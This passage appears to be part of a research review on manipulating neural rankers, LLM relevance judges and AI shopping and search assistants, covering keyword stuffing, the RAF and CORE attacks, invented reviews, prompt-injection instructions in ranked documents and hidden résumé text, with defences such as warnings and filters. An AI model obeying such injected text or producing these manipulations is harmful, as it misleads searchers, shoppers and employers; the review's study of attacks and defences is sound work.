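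"Relevant: false" did better than "relevant: true" in three of the four models, which doesn't support the theory that "relevant: true" works by answering the template's question in advance. The template can't be the whole explanation either, because "information:" had the largest effect of all and is not part of it. Five copies of "important" at the end also raised passages by 26 places in Electra, a BERT-style reranker with no such template. Like the "earthquakes" and "childbirth" that Wang and colleagues found, these words seem to raise scores for reasons nobody has fully explained.

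None of them helped under BM25, which gives no credit for words outside the search query but still counts them towards the document's length. If a search word occurs once in a 58-word passage of average length, adding one other word lowers the search word's BM25 factor from 1.00 to 0.993. Even this small change moved passages down about 22 places, presumably because many of the 1,000 candidates had almost the same score.

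A gain of 64 places is less harmful to searchers than it sounds, because passages near the top of the list moved less than those in the middle, where few people look. Parry and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which irrelevant passages use the most effective insertions and relevant passages use none. On the 2019 queries, monoT5's NDCG@10 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.70 to 0.67. BM25, which these words could not fool, stayed at 0.48, so monoT5 still ranked passages much better than BM25 even under attack.

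### The search query in unrelated passages

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tried the more familiar kind of keyword stuffing. They inserted the search query one to three times into random MS MARCO passages unrelated to the search, and into "scrambled" passages made of random words. The table shows how often these passages ranked first when the query was at the start.

| Model | Random passage, query once | Random passage, query three times | Scrambled passage, query once | Scrambled passage, query three times |
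|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (retriever) | 0.4% | 17.5% | 2.3% | 43.5% |
| BGE-large (retriever) | 0.0% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| MiniLM (reranker) | 13.0% | 24.7% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| monoT5-base (reranker) | 7.6% | 29.3% | 10.5% | 32.8% |
| monoT5-large (reranker) | 4.5% | 27.2% | 16.7% | 39.0% |

With a retriever, the passage had to outrank all 8.8 million passages in the collection, but with a reranker it only had to outrank 100 candidates that BM25 had selected. The 17.5% for BGE-base, a retriever, is therefore at least as worrying as the 29.3% for monoT5-base, a reranker.

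Repeating the query, the oldest technique, still works on neural models. Unlike in BM25, later copies can matter more than the first. BGE-base almost never ranked a passage first after one copy of the query was inserted, but did so in 9.3% of cases after two copies and 17.5% after three. A retriever such as BGE-base condenses the whole passage into one list of numbers, so a single copy may be too small a part of the passage to matter.

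Using the query's exact wording also helps. When Tamber and Lin inserted only the query's main words, repeated three times, random passages ranked first in 19.8% of cases for monoT5-base and 6.6% for BGE-base. Most models were easier to fool with scrambled text than with real passages, perhaps because scrambled text has no topic of its own to compete with the query. As in earlier experiments, inserting the query at the start usually worked best. MiniLM ranked 13.0% of random passages first when the query came at the start and 2.3% when it came at the end.

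These figures may understate the problem outside MS MARCO. When one copy of the query was inserted into a random passage, monoT5-large ranked that passage first in about 4.5% of cases on the TREC queries, compared with 85.2% on SciFact, where the queries are scientific claims, and 98.9% on CLIMATE-FEVER, where they are claims about the climate. Tamber and Lin suggest that the form of the query may be the reason. A passage that repeats a claim might look like it supports the claim, whereas one that repeats a question obviously doesn't answer it. But the rate was also 74.6% on a collection of financial questions, so the form of the query can't fully explain the difference. MonoT5 was trained to rank on MS MARCO, and may be better at detecting irrelevant passages in similar searches.

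A small test in *From Association to Causation* (2026) found the same weakness in a reranker with 568 million parameters. For each of eight topics, the test collection contained one document with the answer and two that only repeated the search words. The reranker placed the stuffed documents at an average rank of 2.06, ahead of the answer at 2.63. Ranking by a plain similarity score gave 2.00 and 2.88, so the reranker helped little despite using much more computation.

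### Language models as judges

An LLM judge has an advantage over these rankers because its prompt defines relevance. On a common scale, a passage scores 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, 2 if its answer is unclear or hidden among other material, 1 if it is related to the query but doesn't answer it, and 0 if it is unrelated to the query.

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models as relevance judges. They noticed that irrelevant passages the models graded highly often contained the words of the query. To find out whether those words were the cause, they generated a passage of 100 random words for each of the 53 TREC 2021 queries and inserted the query at a random position. The correct grade was always 0. With a basic prompt that gave only the scale and asked for a number,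 GPT-4 graded about 26% of the passages as perfectly relevant.

GPT-4 made this mistake less often when the prompt asked it to explain its answer or to grade several aspects separately. Scattering the query's words through the nonsense also caused fewer errors than inserting the query whole. Alaofi and colleagues then used real passages that both GPT-4 and human judges had graded 0. GPT-4 misjudged more of these, but usually gave them only a 1. A search system had returned each passage for that query, so many were probably already close to the topic.

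The insertions had little effect on GPT-4o, a later model, especially in nonsense text. Tamber and Lin used the same basic prompt with GPT-4o, put up to three copies of the query at the start of random passages, and never got a grade of 2 or 3. The 26% came from a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other, and neither shows how language models in general behave.

Newer models are not always more resistant to this attack, either. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, put the query at the start of irrelevant passages and had four small open-weight models grade them. Gemma-3-4B, released in 2025, gave most of the passages the top grade, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B mostly resisted the attack.

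Yu and colleagues also compared inserting the query with inserting two other sentences, to separate the effect of the query's words from that of its meaning. For the query "do goldfish grow", one sentence answered the question without using its words, saying that these orange cyprinids keep getting larger throughout their lives. The other mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words grouped together.

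Gemma usually gave the real answer a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3, so it graded many passages higher for repeating the question than for answering it. It also gave the empty sentence about grouped words about the same grades as the real answer, while Qwen mostly gave that sentence a 0.

However, completely irrelevant passages are the easiest cases for a judge. Tamber and Lin also took passages that GPT-4o had graded 2 and put the query at the start of each. The grade rose to 3 in 46.0% of cases and fell in about 6%. As with spam filters, an added word is most likely to change the result when the text is already near a threshold. Some of the higher grades may be reasonable, since an answer can be easier to follow with the question above it. But the passage contains no more information than before, and the author of a mediocre page could raise its grade just by adding the query as a heading.

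### Unrelated sentences in relevant passages

Tamber and Lin's most successful attack on GPT-4o instead took a passage that answered the query and added an unrelated sentence from another passage. This resembles weaving, in which web spammers copied someone else's article and inserted their own words. When the unrelated sentence came first, GPT-4o gave 53.2% of the passages the top grade and 97.9% a grade of at least 2. Adding a second unrelated sentence did not lower these figures.

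The 97.9% is not an error rate, because the scale's definition of a 2 includes answers hidden among other material, and these passages fit that definition. The 53.2% is harder to defend, because a 3 requires a passage dedicated to the query, and these passages open with an unrelated sentence. Still, they do contain the answer, and a hurried human judge might also give them a 3.

The content of the inserted sentence is the greater concern. GPT-4o gave the top grade to 41.4% of passages that began with a potentially hateful sentence, compared with 63.1% of passages that began with an ordinary sentence of similar length. An author can therefore get people to see an advertisement or an insult by attaching it to a good answer. The author doesn't need to copy that answer, because GPT-4o gave the top grade to every relevant passage of about 200 words that it had written itself, despite the unrelated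 sentence.

Rankers were also vulnerable. MonoT5-base ranked the altered passages first in only 0.4% of cases, but in the top five in 57.3%. The first figure is low because each altered passage had to compete with its own original, which was the model's top-ranked passage for that query.

### Filters and more careful prompts

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognise inserted text. Both training sets contained passages with inserted queries and keywords. They differed only in the unrelated sentences, which were ordinary in one set and potentially hateful in the other.

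Across seven sets of searches, the classifier trained on ordinary sentences missed at most 2.2% of passages with an inserted query and at most 0.5% of those with inserted keywords. It wrongly flagged about 1% of clean passages in most collections. In a collection as large as MS MARCO, its rate of 1.2% means removing about 106,000 clean passages.

The other classifier missed 11.6% of the inserted queries on SciFact and 10.2% on CLIMATE-FEVER. It also flagged 12.6% of clean passages in the financial collection, possibly because the coarse language in online posts looked like inserted abuse. Tamber and Lin conclude that these attacks are hard to detect. The first classifier did better than that conclusion suggests, but it was trained on the attacks it was tested against. The detectors that Chen and colleagues tested were close to useless against attacks they had not been trained on.

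Changing the judge's prompt requires fewer resources. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o to give a 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content and never to give a 3, the top grade, to passages with random, unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with ordinary unrelated sentences that got the top grade fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, averaged over different positions and numbers of sentences. For potentially hateful sentences, it fell from 24.0% to 0.9%. However, the average difference between GPT-4o's grades and those of human judges rose from 0.56 to 0.64 points.

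*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) examined a filter designed for instruction injection, where the inserted text is an instruction to the judge. The researchers inserted either such an instruction or the search query into passages from TREC 2022, in English and seven other languages, including Irish, Thai and Swahili. The judges were GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. The table gives the false-positive rate, which is how often the judge rated a passage higher than humans did.

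| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 26% |
| Search query in English | 27% | 38% |
| Search query in another language | 25–31% | 30–36% |
| Instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
| Instruction in another language | 18–38% | 31–62% |

The rates without an attack are uncertain because Vo and colleagues give 22% and 26% in their results table, the figures used here, but 19% and 23% in their text. Either way, both judges overrated more passages after the query was added, whichever of the eight languages it was in. The Vietnamese version had the largest effect on GPT-OSS-20B. A filter that only looks for the original words would miss a translated query, but a judge that understands many languages can still match it to the original.

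These percentages also aren't comparable to the 26% for GPT-4, because Vo and colleagues calculated rates over all the passages that people had judged, while Alaofi and colleagues used only nonsense text. The relevant baseline is the rate without insertion, which the English query raised by 5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 for Qwen3-32B.

The instructions worked much better here than in the earlier study by Alaofi and colleagues, where almost all the larger models gave a 0 to every nonsense passage that simply stated it contained the exact answer. Vo and colleagues based their instructions on a public competition to fool LLM judges, which probably made the instructions more forceful.

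The filter, PromptArmor, has a language model find and delete injected instructions, in any language the model understands, before the judge grades the passage. Vo and colleagues say that it leaves most inserted search queries in place because a query is not an instruction and legitimate pages often use common questions as headings.

Vo and colleagues' measurements don't fit this explanation well. After filtering, the false-positive rate for inserted queries was 19% to 21% for GPT-OSS-20B, below the 22% without an attack, and 28% to 30% for Qwen3-32B. One possible reason is that the filter sometimes deleted legitimate text, which they noticed when they checked its output by hand. Deleting part of an answer makes a passage look less relevant, and GPT-OSS-20B did underrate slightly more passages after filtering. They don't report how the filter affected passages without an attack, which would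 have shown whether this is the reason.

Vo and colleagues also modified the filter to look for search queries. It then removed nearly all the exact copies, but some reworded queries got past it. With reworded queries, GPT-OSS-20B's false-positive rate after filtering was between 19% and 23%. Whether that is an increase depends on the disputed baseline. Only the English rewordings raised the rate above 22%, but rewordings in several other languages also raised it above 19%. Qwen3-32B was more clearly affected, with a rate of 27% to 32%. Its rate was highest, at up to 35%, when the inserted text resembled an answer but was irrelevant.

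GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B are open-weight models from 2025, and the judges in the other studies are older or smaller, so we can only guess how the leading models of late 2026 would respond. GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 suggests that a query in the middle of nonsense would rarely fool them. It is much weaker evidence of how they would judge passages that are already nearly good enough for a higher grade.

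### Why agreement with people hid the problem

Researchers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its grades with those of human judges. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Alaofi and colleagues counted grades of 2 and 3 as relevant. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 called 53% of the passages relevant and human judges called 33% relevant. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on 73% of the passages. Random judgments at those rates would agree on 49%, so kappa is about 0.47. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies.

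GPT-4's vulnerability barely affects its observed agreement, because the 4,222 passages compared were real search results with no nonsense among them. Even if 1% of them had been nonsense stuffed with the query, and GPT-4 had called 26% of those perfectly relevant, the agreement would have fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Kappa also doesn't show what the errors have in common. GPT-4 was right 92% of the time when it called a passage irrelevant, but only 56% of the time when it called one relevant. The irrelevant passages it mistook for relevant ones contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. The figures for GPT-4o were 81% and 71%, so it too may give too much credit for matching words in ordinary search results, even though it resists them in nonsense. But passages with more of the query's words may be closer to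 the topic and harder to judge, which could also explain the pattern.

Yu and colleagues found the same bias towards high grades in their small models. When the models only had to decide whether a passage was relevant, they overrated between 19% and 45% of passages and underrated between 2% and 11%. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so discarding low-confidence grades would not help much. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) reports that disagreements between LLMs and people were concentrated in certain kinds of search, such as requests for definitions, policy questions and ambiguous queries.

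### Consequences for search systems that rely on the labels

Errors in individual labels matter less if the aim is only to find out which of several search systems is best, since overrating every system's results equally doesn't change their order. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of LLM labels from eight research teams. No set had a kappa above 0.29 on the four-grade scale, but nearly all ranked search systems much as human labels did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.83 and 0.95. A tau of 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings.

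This no longer holds if one system benefits more than others from the judge's mistakes. Suppose system A returns seven relevant passages and three stuffed ones in its top ten, and system B returns eight relevant passages and two irrelevant ones without the search words. Human judges would give A a precision of 0.7 and B 0.8. A judge that accepts the stuffed passages would give A 1.0 and B 0.8, and the operator would switch to A, which is easier to spam.

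Rahmani and colleagues describe how Clarke and Dietz built a set of search results with the same method that had produced the LLM labels for a TREC competition. The results scored consistently higher with those labels than with human ones, without any need for stuffed pages. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) calls this circularity and notes that many researchers have warned of it but few have measured it.

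How much the errors matter also depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested LLM labels on a collection in Brazilian Portuguese and found them too positive. It recommends the labels for comparing systems by NDCG@10 or by the position of the first relevant result, but not by precision at 10, which ignores the order of the results.

Training a ranker on such labels could make keyword stuffing more effective. Search systems often return irrelevant passages because they contain the words of the query, and the judge then has to label these passages. If it labels many of them relevant, the ranker learns to reward matching words even when the passage doesn't answer the query. Alaofi and colleagues warn of this risk, but they did not train a ranker to measure it.

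## Language models that rank products, sources and applicants, 2023 to 2026

An AI shopping assistant ranks ten products, and an AI search tool decides which of several pages to rely on. In both cases, the model's prompt contains an author's text alongside the texts it competes with, whereas an LLM judge grades one passage at a time.

### How AI search builds an answer

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes, step by step, a design similar to that of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time. A user might ask, for example, which camera to take on a diving trip.

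1. A language model turns the question into simpler search queries, such as "waterproof camera" and "camera depth rating".
2. A search engine retrieves pages for each query and ranks them.
3. A language model summarises each page. Some systems skip this step and use the full text.
4. A language model writes an answer from this material and cites the pages it used.

Shopping assistants usually have a further step, in which a language model orders the retrieved products before the user sees them.

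A page's wording can matter at every step after the model turns the user's question into search queries. A page that contains the words of a query is more likely to be retrieved, although its author sees neither the question nor the queries. A summary may keep the page's main claim and drop its keywords. In the last step, the wording can affect how early the answer cites the page and how much space it gets. Attempts to influence these steps are called generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation.

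Stuffed keywords could therefore help a page get into the prompt but then not help it there, or even harm it. Most experiments can't detect the first effect because, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out, researchers usually keep the set of retrieved documents fixed. This isolates the effect of wording on the language model but leaves out retrieval, where keyword stuffing has the longest record of success.

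### Keyword stuffing once a page is in the prompt

Aggarwal and colleagues tested keyword stuffing directly. For each of 1,000 test queries, they took the top five Google results, picked one at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, one of which added more keywords from the query. GPT-3.5 then wrote answers from the five pages. The team also tried some of the rewrites on Perplexity, a commercial AI search tool.

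"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" measured a web page's visibility in an AI-generated answer in two ways. The first was the page's share of the words in the answer, with earlier words counting for more. For the second, "subjective impression", GPT-3.5 graded each citation on qualities such as its relevance, its influence on the answer and how likely a user was to click on it.

| Change to the page | GPT-3.5: share of answer | GPT-3.5: impression | Perplexity: share of answer | Perplexity: impression |
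|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Keywords added | 17.7 | 20.2 | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 | 32.1 |

Keyword stuffing reduced a page's share of the answer by 8% in the GPT-3.5 system and 9% on Perplexity. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that the technique does not work on AI search, but it raised the impression score by 5% and 14%, respectively. Part of that rise could be judging error, because sentences based on a stuffed page may repeat more of the query's words, and LLM judges tend to overrate text that does. Even if the whole rise was real, adding quotations or statistics did better on both measures.

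The 2023 evidence comes from old models, and later benchmarks mostly left out keyword stuffing. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the 2023 study's other rewrites, plus two new ones, on more than 1,900 search queries covering retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. It measured changes in the order in which the answer cited its sources, so a page that moved from fourth citation to second gained two places.

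With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, only three combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain. The largest gain, 0.36 places, came from opening retail pages with a summary written for language models. Of those pages, 61% kept their position, 26% rose and 13% fell. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in 2023, moved pages down by half a place on web questions and by 0.8 places on debates. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewrite produced a significant gain in any subject.

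Puerto and colleagues then left the text alone and changed only where the page stood in the prompt.

| Subject | Best rewrite, places gained | Page placed first in the prompt, places gained |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| Books | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| Web questions | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| News | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Debates | 0.32 | 1.54 |

An author can rewrite a page but can't directly put it first in somebody else's prompt, so the two columns are not equally available options. If an AI search tool passes pages to the model in the order its search engine ranked them, though, an author can get the first position by ranking first in that search engine. Conventional search optimisation would then help more than anything written for the language model. Keyword stuffing could also help indirectly wherever it still improves a page's retrieval rank, but none of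 these studies measured that effect.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, makes the same point in response to claims that the later benchmark refutes the earlier one. It also finds that commercial claims about GEO go further than the evidence supports.

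### Rewriting product listings

Shopping is easier to study because the output is a ranked list. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, collected 13,746 requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods, had language models rewrite them as messages to a shopping assistant, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. Five models ranked the listings before and after GPT-4.1 revised one of them. GPT-4.1 did not see the request, since a seller wouldn't either.

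Bagga and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction to make the listing rank higher had essentially no effect, changing its position by −0.03 places on average. They then tried fifteen more elaborate instructions based on common generative engine optimization (GEO) advice, and eleven did worse than the single sentence.

The instructions worked better when a model refined them. After each batch of listings, this model used the current instruction's results with several ranking models to propose a new version. The table shows the average number of places gained in a list of ten, across the five ranking models.

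| Initial instruction | As written | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Use rare vocabulary | −0.27 | +0.29 |
| Highlight the product's unique advantages | +0.03 | +0.26 |
| Write like an advertisement | −1.82 | +0.20 |
| Add questions and answers | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Use a confident, assertive tone | −0.64 | +0.12 |

The improvements over the starting points are large, but the final gains are all less than a third of a place. A seller could gain more by giving the one-sentence instruction to a stronger rewriting model such as GPT-5, which produced an average gain of 0.56 places.

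The optimised instructions had converged on similar requirements: factual, clearly structured, keyword-rich text that matched what buyers might search for. Following one of them, GPT-4.1 added a line of "related search terms" to a listing for shoe insoles, much like the keywords tag on a 1990s web page. Listings written with that instruction fell 0.09 places on average, but the fifteen instructions differed in too many ways to show whether the keywords helped.

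### Text optimised to move one product

Other researchers have gone beyond honestly rewriting listings and looked for text that moves a chosen product up a list regardless of its merits.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, adapted the gradient searches that had worked on classifiers and neural rankers. Their method, RAF, adds 30 tokens to the end of a product's description, one at a time. For each position it uses the ranking model's derivatives to shortlist 512 tokens, then calculates two penalties for every token on the shortlist:

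combined loss = w(target) · L(target) + w(fluency) · L(fluency)

L(target) is low if the model is likely to begin its ranking with the attacker's product. L(fluency) is low if the token is a likely continuation of the text so far. The weight on fluency changes from token to token:

w(fluency) = β · (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, and H_max is its highest possible value. The experiments set β to 2, which makes the weight 1.5 when uncertainty is a quarter of the maximum and 0.5 when it is three quarters. RAF therefore tends to use a natural-sounding word when only a few would fit, and has more freedom to pick a word that helps the product when many would.

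The test covered fictional books, cameras and coffee machines, and used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Earlier tests had always put the attacked product last in the list given to the model. Xing and colleagues shuffled the list, so a product without added text should have an average rank of about 5.5. The table averages their results over the four models.

| Method | Books | Cameras | Coffee machines |
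|---|---|---|---|
| RAF | 4.52 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| StealthRank (an earlier fluent method) | 6.04 | 5.16 | 5.77 |
| Strategic text sequences (an earlier method) | 6.24 | 6.47 | 6.00 |

RAF gained 1 to 2.5 places. In the shuffled test, the strategic text sequences ranked worse than 5.5 with every model and category, so some of their previously reported success may have depended on the product's position in the list. RAF's text also read much more naturally, with a perplexity between 11 and 29.

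RAF needs a model's derivatives, which the companies behind commercial assistants don't provide. An attacker can write the text using an open model's derivatives and hope that it also works on the commercial model, or use a method that doesn't need them.

### Added reasoning and invented reviews

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, took the second route with a method called CORE. It needs only the ranked list that the target model returns:

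1. A language model receives the search query, the competing products and the ranking that the attacker wants, and drafts an argument for that ranking.
2. The attacker adds the draft to the product's description and asks the target model to rank the products.
3. If the result is too far from the desired ranking, another call to the language model revises the draft, and the attacker tries again.

The text is either reasoning that compares the products as a careful shopper might, or the same reasoning rewritten as an invented review by someone who has bought the product.

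Jin and colleagues collected 200 products in each of 15 categories and saved the top ten results of an Amazon search for each. They then tried to raise the ranking of the product in last place. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 through APIs rather than through a shopping product.

Without added text, none of the last-placed products reached the top five, because the models mostly kept the order of the list they were given. With the better of the two forms of added text for each model, 80.3% of the products reached first place and 91.4% reached the top five. Jin and colleagues also tried meaningless strings of characters, optimised on a small open model. With GPT-4o, these strings moved a little over a third of products to first place in several categories. The strings had a perplexity above 1,000, compared with about 30 for ordinary descriptions, while the reviews stayed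 close to ordinary text.

These success rates are far higher than any in the rewriting studies, for several reasons. CORE adds an argument aimed at one search query and one set of competitors, while the rewriting model in E-GEO did not receive the request. CORE also tries again after a failure, using the same target model and the same list. A seller whose customers phrase their requests differently and whose competitors change from day to day would not have a fixed query and list to test against. The target models also had no instructions to distrust the text they were given.

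### A test on live products

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, moved the test to real pages and real assistants. They invented 80 brands in unusual categories and, for each one, published six pages about the same product on a public website. One page had a plain description and reviews made from templates. The other five were each rewritten with a different method, including CORE, which three of the researchers had also worked on. Prices differed by at most 0.2%.

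The researchers then gave links to the six pages to ChatGPT (using GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok, and asked which product was best. They also gave the text directly to several models without web access. The table shows some of the results with slightly different prices. If the method made no difference, each version would come first for about 17% of brands.

| Model | CORE first | Original first | CORE's average rank (of 6) |
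|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, live pages | 76.3% | 2.5% | 1.74 |
| Grok, live pages | 67.5% | 0.0% | 2.21 |
| Gemini, live pages | 66.3% | 10.0% | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 57.5% | 1.3% | 2.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text only | 2.6% | 44.9% | 5.56 |

The effect seen in a simulation with 2024 and 2025 models persisted on three live assistants in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, ranked the CORE version last on average and most often preferred the plain original. Kong and colleagues do not explain why. Claude also refused to rank the products of two brands, so its figures cover 78 brands.

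Several features of the test favoured CORE. For products that had not yet won, the researchers fed ChatGPT's live rankings back into CORE's optimiser for further rounds before freezing the text, which they did not do for the other methods. The product names also included the name of the method that had written the page. CORE took 76.3% of first places on ChatGPT with neutral names, compared with 83.8% in a similar run with the method names. The six products were also identical, so little besides the wording could affect the ranking. A real buyer's assistant would also have brands, ratings and differences in quality to go on.

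The order of the links also mattered. At equal prices, ChatGPT put CORE first for 93.8% of brands when its link headed the list and for 73.8% when it came last. Gemini put CORE first for 28.8% of brands when its link headed the list and 23.8% when it came last, but for 82.5% when the order was random. A random order puts a given link first or last about a third of the time, so even if Gemini had put CORE first every time its link was in between, the random-order figure would have been only about 75%. Something besides CORE's position probably differed between the runs, which makes any single percentage from a live assistant less reliable.

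Kong and colleagues also checked whether the product's specifications supported the numbers in the rewritten descriptions. The version that added statistics failed for all 80 brands because its instructions, taken from the 2023 method, allow hypothetical data. One description listed an 18% improvement in heat retention that appears nowhere in the specifications. Only one of CORE's 80 descriptions failed, but the check did not cover reviews, which CORE had also rewritten.

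The test used live pages, but the assistants were given the links and did not have to find the pages on the open web. In a separate run, they got only the address of a brand's page and had to open the products from there. CORE's share of first places then fell from 76.3% to 46.3% on ChatGPT and rose slightly on Grok. On the open web, a seller's page would have to be retrieved before any gain in ranking could matter. Kong and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, SAGEO Arena, which reran the search step after the rewriting and found that some of the gains disappeared because pages were not retrieved.

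### Instructions to the ranking model

An attacker can also give the model direct instructions, rather than argue for a product as CORE does. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues of two kinds of instruction. One replaces the model's task with an order to name the document that contains the instruction. The other keeps the task but redefines relevance so that this document qualifies.

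An LLM can rank documents by picking the better of two (pairwise), picking the best of a small set (setwise), or putting a whole list in order (listwise). Pairwise and setwise systems combine many such choices into a final ranking.

Yin and colleagues first had each model choose without any interference, then added an instruction to a document that it had not chosen. The attack succeeded if the model now put that document first. The table shows success rates on documents from TREC 2019, in sets or lists of four, with the instruction at the end of the document. (It leaves out the order to name the document in listwise ranking, because the 2025 prompt for that case contained an error.)

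| Ranking model | Pairwise: new task | Pairwise: new criteria | Setwise: new task | Setwise: new criteria | Listwise: new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
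| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | no valid lists |

Larger models were mostly easier to manipulate, plausibly because they are better at following instructions, including those inserted by an attacker. One exception was Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, which followed the instruction to name the document in 99.9% of pairs.

Flan-T5, an older model from Google, was almost immune. It has a separate encoder, which processes the whole input in both directions before the model writes anything. Yin and colleagues think this helps it resist an instruction at the end of the prompt. But Flan-T5 couldn't produce a valid ranked list in this test even without an attack, so it may just be worse at following unfamiliar instructions. In the setwise format, it still ranked ordinary search results nearly as well as Llama-3.3-70B, with an NDCG@10 of 0.69 against 0.73.

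The instruction's position in the document made little difference in most pairwise tests. In the setwise format, placing it at the end often worked better, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas keyword stuffing usually works best at the start. Attacks also tended to succeed more often on collections of short documents, perhaps because an instruction makes up more of a 50-word text than of a 300-word one.

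Yin and colleagues used BM25 to retrieve 100 candidates per query and added an instruction to every candidate that people had judged irrelevant. When the instruction came at the end and ordered the model to name the document, Llama-3.3-70B's NDCG@10 fell from 0.73 to 0.07, far below the 0.51 that BM25 scored without a language model. Flan-T5-XL's score barely changed. This test is close to a worst case, because in a real search only one or two pages might contain an instruction, and they could not push every good result out of the top ten.

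### Warning the model

The models in that test had no warning about manipulated documents. Bagga and colleagues added a warning to the ranking prompt, telling the model to rank manipulative listings lower and flag them as questionable. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite listings in fourteen dishonest ways, including direct instructions, fake reviews, fake awards and keyword stuffing, and tested 200 cases of each on the five ranking models.

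The more often a model flagged an attack, the more places the product tended to lose in the ranking, so a seller who uses crude methods can easily end up ranked lower. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of the attacks, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama missed more of them.

The researchers also used an optimiser to search for attacks that would rank well without being flagged. It started from an instruction to use extreme superlatives and guarantees. GPT-5 flagged every resulting listing, and the product fell 4.14 places. After six rounds, the instruction called for a neutral tone and no exaggeration. GPT-5 and the other four models then flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and GPT-5 moved the product up by 0.52 places. Two other dishonest starting instructions led to similar results.

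Bagga and colleagues take this as a sign that, with the warning in place, products rise because their descriptions improve. That is reasonable for superlatives, which a reader can recognise, but less so for an invented review in a calm voice, because a ranking model that has only the listing can't tell whether a customer wrote it. The optimiser's search was also limited to six rounds from three dishonest starting points, and they did not test CORE's approach of tailoring the text to one search query.

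### Research agents, Google's policy and résumés

All of these attacks begin with a page or listing that the author controls, but a 2026 study from Cornell Tech used other people's pages. Research agents are AI tools that run many searches and write a report on what they find, and some community pages keep turning up in those searches. When about 13 words were planted on such pages, they appeared in the agents' reports. An attacker who adds a sentence to a page that search engines already rank highly doesn't have to get a new page ranked, a step that most GEO studies skip.

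Google extended its spam policy to AI answers in 2026, so text written to manipulate an answer falls under the same kind of rule as text written to manipulate search results. A website that also depends on ordinary search traffic could easily lose more from a penalty than it gains from a few extra mentions in AI answers.

Job applicants have less to lose from being caught by any one employer, and some hide instructions in their résumés. A May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés found hidden instructions in about 1 per cent of them. The technique descends from the invisible keywords on early web pages, but the hidden text now contains instructions for the software.

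That figure counts attempts and is not evidence that anyone got an interview this way. The experiments on document ranking make it plausible that an unprotected model would follow such an instruction when comparing applicants, but the effect may be weaker because a résumé is much longer than a 50-word passage. The result would also depend on whether the employer's software compares applicants or scores each one separately, whether it removes invisible text first, and whether a person reads the résumé before anyone is invited.

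## Rankings when many authors adapt, 2015 to 2026

A job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé may move up the employer's list, but if every applicant does it, hardly anyone gains and the list becomes less reliable. Most attack studies miss this effect because they change one author's text and keep the competing texts the same. A separate line of research, mostly game theory and small contests, lets all the authors respond.

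### Setting a threshold that authors know about

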